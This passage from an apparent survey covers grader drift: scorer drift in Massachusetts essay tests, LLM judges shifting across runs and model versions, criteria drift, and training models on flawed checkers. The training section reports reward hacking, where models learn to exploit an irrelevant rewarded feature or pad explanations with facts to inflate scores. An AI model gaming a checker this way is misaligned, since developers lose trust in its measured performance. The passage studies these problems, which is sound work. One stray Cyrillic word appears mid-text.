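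A program can check less of the rubric in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording of HealthBench's general criteria. By majority vote, the models classified about 70% of the criteria as calling for a value judgment rather than a check of facts or procedure. The three models agreed only moderately, so the figure is approximate. For the woman starting insulin, a program could compare a suggested dose with her prescription and confirm that the answer mentions needles. But it could not judge whether two sentences about fine needles are enough for someone frightened of injecting herself every day.

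## Grader drift, from student essays to LLM judges

Every error rate reported so far describes a checker at one point in time. *Grader drift* is a change in a checker's grades or error rates that does not reflect a change in the quality of the work. A person who grades essays for weeks can gradually become stricter or more lenient, and exam boards knew about this problem long before LLM judges existed.

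### How testing bodies look for drift

*Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes how the Massachusetts education department (DESE) prepares scorers for its MCAS school tests. Scorers discuss the rubric and example essays, practise on a training set, and then have two chances to score a qualifying set accurately. Anyone who fails both times may not score the question they trained on.

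The qualifying set shows that a scorer applies the right standard at the start. To find out whether the standard has changed since, a testing body can have the scorer grade the same fixed set of essays again later, ideally mixed in with new ones. Here is an invented example with five essays:

| Essay | Score in March | Score in May |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
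| E | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The essays are the same, so the scorer has become stricter by an average of 0.6 points. Suppose the average score of new students' essays fell from 3.5 to 3.1 over the same period. By the March standard, the new essays would average about 3.7, so the students' writing improved even though their scores fell. Adding 0.6 to every score would correct the average but not each essay's score, since only the better essays lost a point. Five essays are also too few to rule out chance.

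Many testing bodies now use software for part of this work. ACT (2026), which runs a US college admissions test, defines automated scoring as using an algorithm, called the engine, to imitate human scoring. Massachusetts became interested in automated scoring because it could return results faster, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). The state's engine learns from thousands of essays that people have scored. In grades 3 to 8, the engine scores each essay first and people also score 10% of them, while in grade 10 a person also scores every essay.

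Texas also sends essays to a person when its engine has low confidence in the score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine performed poorly on those essays, which suggests that the rule identifies essays that need a human scorer.

### The wrong essay scores in Massachusetts

In 2025 the Massachusetts engine gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that an elementary school teacher in Lowell discovered the problem in mid-July, when she noticed that preliminary scores did not match her students' essays. A district official re-read three of them. One score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the третий essay had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored,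 and the state says the problem was resolved in early August. The state described the cause only as a temporary "technical issue".

The number of students affected is unclear. The state spoke of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

It is also unclear why human scoring didn't reveal the fault. If people scored a random 10% of the essays, they should have read about 140 of the affected ones. But 140 bad scores among 75,000 double-scored essays would hardly change the overall agreement between people and the engine, so someone would have had to examine the largest disagreements one by one to find the fault.

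Re-scoring a fixed set would probably have missed this fault too. Only about one essay in 540 was affected, so if the fault occurred at random, a set of 20 essays would have had a 96% chance of including no affected essays. Fixed sets are good at detecting a change of standard that affects most essays, but they usually miss rare faults.

An LLM judge's grades can vary from run to run. They can also change because the provider replaces the model, people revise the criteria, or the judge receives a different kind of work. A check that detects one kind of change may miss another.

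### The same judge grading the same output twice

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of runs with the most common verdict}}{\text{number of runs}}.$$

If a judge prefers response A in 43 runs and response B in 7, the flip rate is 14%. Two runs would disagree 24% of the time, because either one could be the run that prefers B.

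The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

These figures are probably too high for most current uses. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, were small, older models. Yagubyan also deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which the judges scored at about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the responses varied between runs, so some flips may have been caused by order rather than chance.

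Repetition mattered less in a larger study of essay grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from four companies score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on the 0 to 1,000 scale of the national school-leaving exam. Differences between repeated scores accounted for 7.8% of the total variance, compared with 16.7% for differences in strictness between judges. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge.

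Averaging several runs also helps. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with an average probability of 95%. But this only recovers the verdict the judge usually gives. If the judge is consistently too strict, a hundred runs will produce a stable score that is still too low.

### A new version of the judge

Random variation moves some grades up and others down. When a provider replaces the model, most grades can move in the same direction. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 essays:

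| Older model → newer model | Average change in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years would see scores drop by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well. Sonnet had become more lenient in the previous update, so a developer can't predict the direction of a shift from the company or the model family. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five cases, improving in two and worsening in two.

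The largest shifts come from a study of peer review. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 recent models review papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, before the conference had made its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. On a main sample of 24 papers, minus a few that a model might have recognised, successive versions of Claude Opus voted to accept these shares:

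| Version | Share of papers accepted |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 17% |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |

Human reviewers gave the same papers a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews. Of 22 papers, Opus 5.5 rejected 15 that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. Running either version a second time changed the verdict on only one paper. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. It fell by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini on 60 papers, but OpenAI's models never accepted more than 29%.

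The swings were this large partly because the judges hardly used the ends of the scale. Of 475 reviews, 473 gave a 2 or a 3, so a modest change in strictness can move most papers across the acceptance threshold. When the judges were told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%, and Opus 4.6's rate rose to 92%.

Guo then tested whether the newer models wrote harsher reviews or gave lower ratings for the same review. He removed all scores and recommendations from the written reviews and had each version rate the other's text. Replacing Opus 4.6's reviews with Opus 5.5's lowered the share of papers accepted by 35 percentage points on average, whichever version did the rating. After a model rewrote the reviews in neutral language, the difference was still 24 points, so tone explains only part of it. The rewritten Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses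 per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked the listed weaknesses against the text of 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

So the newer version may find more real faults. That could make it a better reviewer, but it doesn't show that 12% is the right share to accept, since every paper has weaknesses. Human reviewers are not a firm standard either, since across more than 36,000 submissions, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Guo has registered tests against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026. Whichever version does better, a pass mark chosen for Opus 4.6 doesn't carry over to Opus 5.5.

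### Why the average is not enough

The two Opus versions agreed much better on which papers were best. On a second set of 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, even though the shares they accepted differed by 44 points. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate these two kinds of change, and add a third, with a simple model of a judge. The score that version *v* gives to an output *x* is

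$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\big).$$

Here *z*(*x*) is a list of assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights *w<sub>v</sub>* determine how much each criterion counts, *b<sub>v</sub>* is the judge's general generosity, and *g<sub>v</sub>* turns the total into a score on the scale. A new version can change any of the last three. This invented example shows what each change does to four essays:

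| Essay | Old version | Less generous (*b* falls) | Different weights (*w* changes) | Flat scale (*g* changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

If the new version only grades every essay one point lower, adding a point to each new score corrects the difference. If it weights the grading criteria differently, no calculation can turn the old scores into the new ones, and the developer has to regrade the old essays with the new version. The average score still stays at 3.5, so a developer who monitored only the average would miss the change. If the new version gives every essay the same score, it is useless for the task.

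Zhang and Yang found real examples of drift by having the old and new versions of three open models grade 348 research proposals. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly made the judge more generous, by about a third of a standard deviation. The update from Gemma 3 to 4 may have made it stricter, but the evidence is weak. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. If a funder had used it to pick the top 30%, 59% of the selection would have differed from the previous version's. Rewording the instructions partly restored the range of scores. The same model graded code without this problem, so developers have to test a new judge on the task it will do.

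They propose a test of about 200 calls before a new version of a grader goes into use. It first checks whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking has changed more than it would if the old version were rerun, and finally whether only the overall score level has shifted. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the test also gave a fitting diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

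Detecting a change in the overall level of scores takes few essays. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 fixed essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, needed about 100 essays. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of essays. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 points. A 133-point shift is 12 times that, but a 19-point shift is less than twice. With 100 essays, the standard error drops to 5 points. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for 110,571 calls, so grading 20 essays three times would cost about 25 cents.

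Editing a judge's instructions has much the same effect as replacing the model. When Guo deleted one sentence telling reviewers not to inflate or deflate their scores, the share of papers accepted rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it grades, creates artificial drift by substituting a smaller model and, separately, by giving the same model stricter instructions. Evaluators should therefore regrade a fixed set of outputs after any change to the prompt, even if the model stays the same.

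### When people change the criteria

The people who write a judge's criteria can drift too. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their minds about what the criteria should be. Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and named it *criteria drift*. Yagubyan cites their work for its argument that developers should compare a judge with human graders on each new task.

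Suppose a teacher labels 100 comments on student programs as good or bad. After 40, she sees one that gives away the whole solution and decides that such comments are bad. She had already labeled ten like it as good. An LLM judge that applies her final criteria perfectly will disagree with her on those ten, so its measured agreement is 90% and it appears to have rejected ten good comments. To measure the judge fairly, she has to grade the first 40 again.

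Testing bodies reduce grader drift by settling the rubric and the example essays before scoring begins. Developers of AI systems often can't do that completely, because they don't know what mistakes a new model will make until they read its outputs.

The reverse problem occurs when the criteria change and nobody updates the checker. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues measured this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) for a formal checker that decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's actions. They built a set of rules covering 124,416 possible situations, then removed one rule at a time to imitate an outdated copy. Depending on which rule was missing, the checker decided 2.3% to 10.1% of situations wrongly. Running it again would not reveal the errors, because it applies the old rules consistently.

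### When the judge stays the same and the outputs change

A judge's error rates can also change even when its model, instructions and criteria stay the same. For example, the false positive rate of the judge without reference answers rose from 32% to 83% as the models it graded became stronger.

Gupta and Joshi took that result from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 language models as both solvers and judges on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each problem, a judge saw about eight answers from each solver, half of them correct where possible. This balance matters because strong models give fewer wrong answers, and the researchers wanted to know how hard each one was to spot.

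The judges were much more likely to accept wrong answers from stronger solvers, but only slightly more likely to accept their right answers. On harder problems, the judges rejected more right answers but did not consistently accept more wrong ones. The models are now fairly old. A newer judge would probably do better on the same answers, but newer solvers would also make subtler mistakes.

The change can exaggerate a model's progress. Suppose an old model is right 50% of the time and a new one 70%, and the judge rejects 4% of right answers from both. With the two false positive rates above, the judge accepts 64% of the old model's answers and 92% of the new model's. The measured gain is 28 points instead of 20. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 75% to 73%, even though the new model is right more often.

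Weaker models benefit from the same effect when a judge filters their answers. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap between a small and a larger version of Google's Gemma 2 shrank by 76%, because the small model's mistakes were easier to remove.

People have to grade a sample of the new outputs to detect this kind of drift, because re-scoring a fixed set will produce the same grades as before. The 10% of essays that people score in Massachusetts serve this purpose, because they come from the current year's students. A testing body also needs the fixed set, because if the engine and the human scorers became stricter together, their scores would still agree, and only re-scoring the old essays would reveal the change.

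### Training a model on a drifting judge

Training a model on a judge's grades changes the model's outputs, and the judge's errors can change with them. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the effect depends more on the kind of error than on how often it occurs.

Random errors by the checker mostly slow learning down. In GRPO, a common training method, the model produces several answers to a problem, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, regardless of their content. Right answers then earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so the training signal is weaker but still favours right answers. This difference is called Youden's index, or J. If J is zero, the model learns nothing about correctness, and if J is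 negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, random errors can also lower the final result, by as much as 30.7 points in one study.

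A false positive that the model can learn to produce is more dangerous. In the controlled experiment described at the beginning, a checker that always rewarded one irrelevant feature reduced the model's success rate almost to zero. With a milder fault, learning stalled at a success rate of 64.3%, about 21 points below the result with a clean checker. When the checker rewarded the irrelevant feature only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

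The damage depended on how much more reward the trick earned than an ordinary attempt, multiplied by how often the model used the trick before training. If ordinary attempts earn a reward 80% of the time, a trick has an advantage only if it works more often than that. A model also can't learn a trick that it never tries. Occasionally using a perfect checker helped, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second training step, and even then the model kept using the trick.

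Measuring real performance makes the collapse easy to see, but this is usually impossible to do for every output during training. Arunkumar and colleagues designed a task where it was possible. A small model had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action, and the researchers could calculate exactly which facts mattered. Training with an exact checker raised the accuracy score of the model's explanations from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

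They then used a checker that rewarded explanations for including enough facts to settle the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones. By the end, the score from this checker was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to list nearly every fact, and in one explanation it cited eight when only three mattered. With a checker that scored only whether the model said "allow" or "block", the model was almost always right, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all its answers earned the same reward and it learned nothing.

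An LLM judge did no harm in this experiment, which suggests that judges are not all equally risky. The evidence is limited to small models and one kind of task. When the experiment was repeated in other set-ups, the lenient checker lowered the true score in all ten runs, but the loss varied in size and was clearly larger than chance in only seven.

A judge's errors can also become more frequent during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model with medical rubrics. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a stronger judge. A developer who measured the weak judge only before training would have greatly underestimated how often it was wrong by the end.

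### Why pinning works better for formal checkers

Formal checkers change as well. A new version of Mathlib may rename a theorem or alter a definition, and an old proof that used it will fail to compile even though its reasoning is still valid. Updates can also remove false positives, as when Lean's developers fixed the bug behind the Collatz disproof. In other cases, an updated checker can accept a proof on which it previously gave no verdict, as happened with con-leche and the Riemann proof.

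A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts, particularly in scripts that compare mathematical answers. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used scripts accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Two research groups could therefore report different scores for the same model while using what looks like the same checker.

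The usual remedy is *pinning*, or continuing to use one exact version. It works well for formal checkers because users can keep their own copy. A Lean project can record which versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs, and anyone can download them and repeat the check later. Sutherland's comparison of Mathlib files for the Riemann proof relied on such copies. With the same files and enough time and memory, the kernel should give the same result every time.

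Users of a hosted model can't keep a copy of it to reuse or compare with later versions. Some model names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a different version, and the provider can also change the software that runs the model. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge grade the same 12 essays at three points during the study. Before the third, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and closed Sunkavalli's access to it. The model had graded all the Portuguese essays by then but none of the English ones. A school that lost access to its grading model in this way could not grade this year's essays by last year's standard, even if it had recorded the model's name.

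Open models avoid this problem. Zhang and Yang pinned the exact version of each of the six judges in their main experiment, so others can use the same ones. But the grades are repeatable only if the user also fixes the instructions, the temperature and the software that runs the model.

Pinning a grader to one version also preserves its faults. The Collatz disproof got past nanoda only because the copy of nanoda was a week out of date. With a formal proof, people can simply keep the old version so that others can reproduce the result, and also run the proof through the latest checkers. If two versions disagree, somebody can trace the difference to a bug, a missing feature or a changed definition. Disagreements between versions of an LLM judge about an essay usually can't be traced to a fault like this, so a person has to grade the essay.

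A pinned judge can also become less reliable as newer models make mistakes that it can't detect. A pinned kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so it doesn't accept more wrong proofs as mistakes get subtler, unless a model is strong enough to find an unfixed bug in the kernel.
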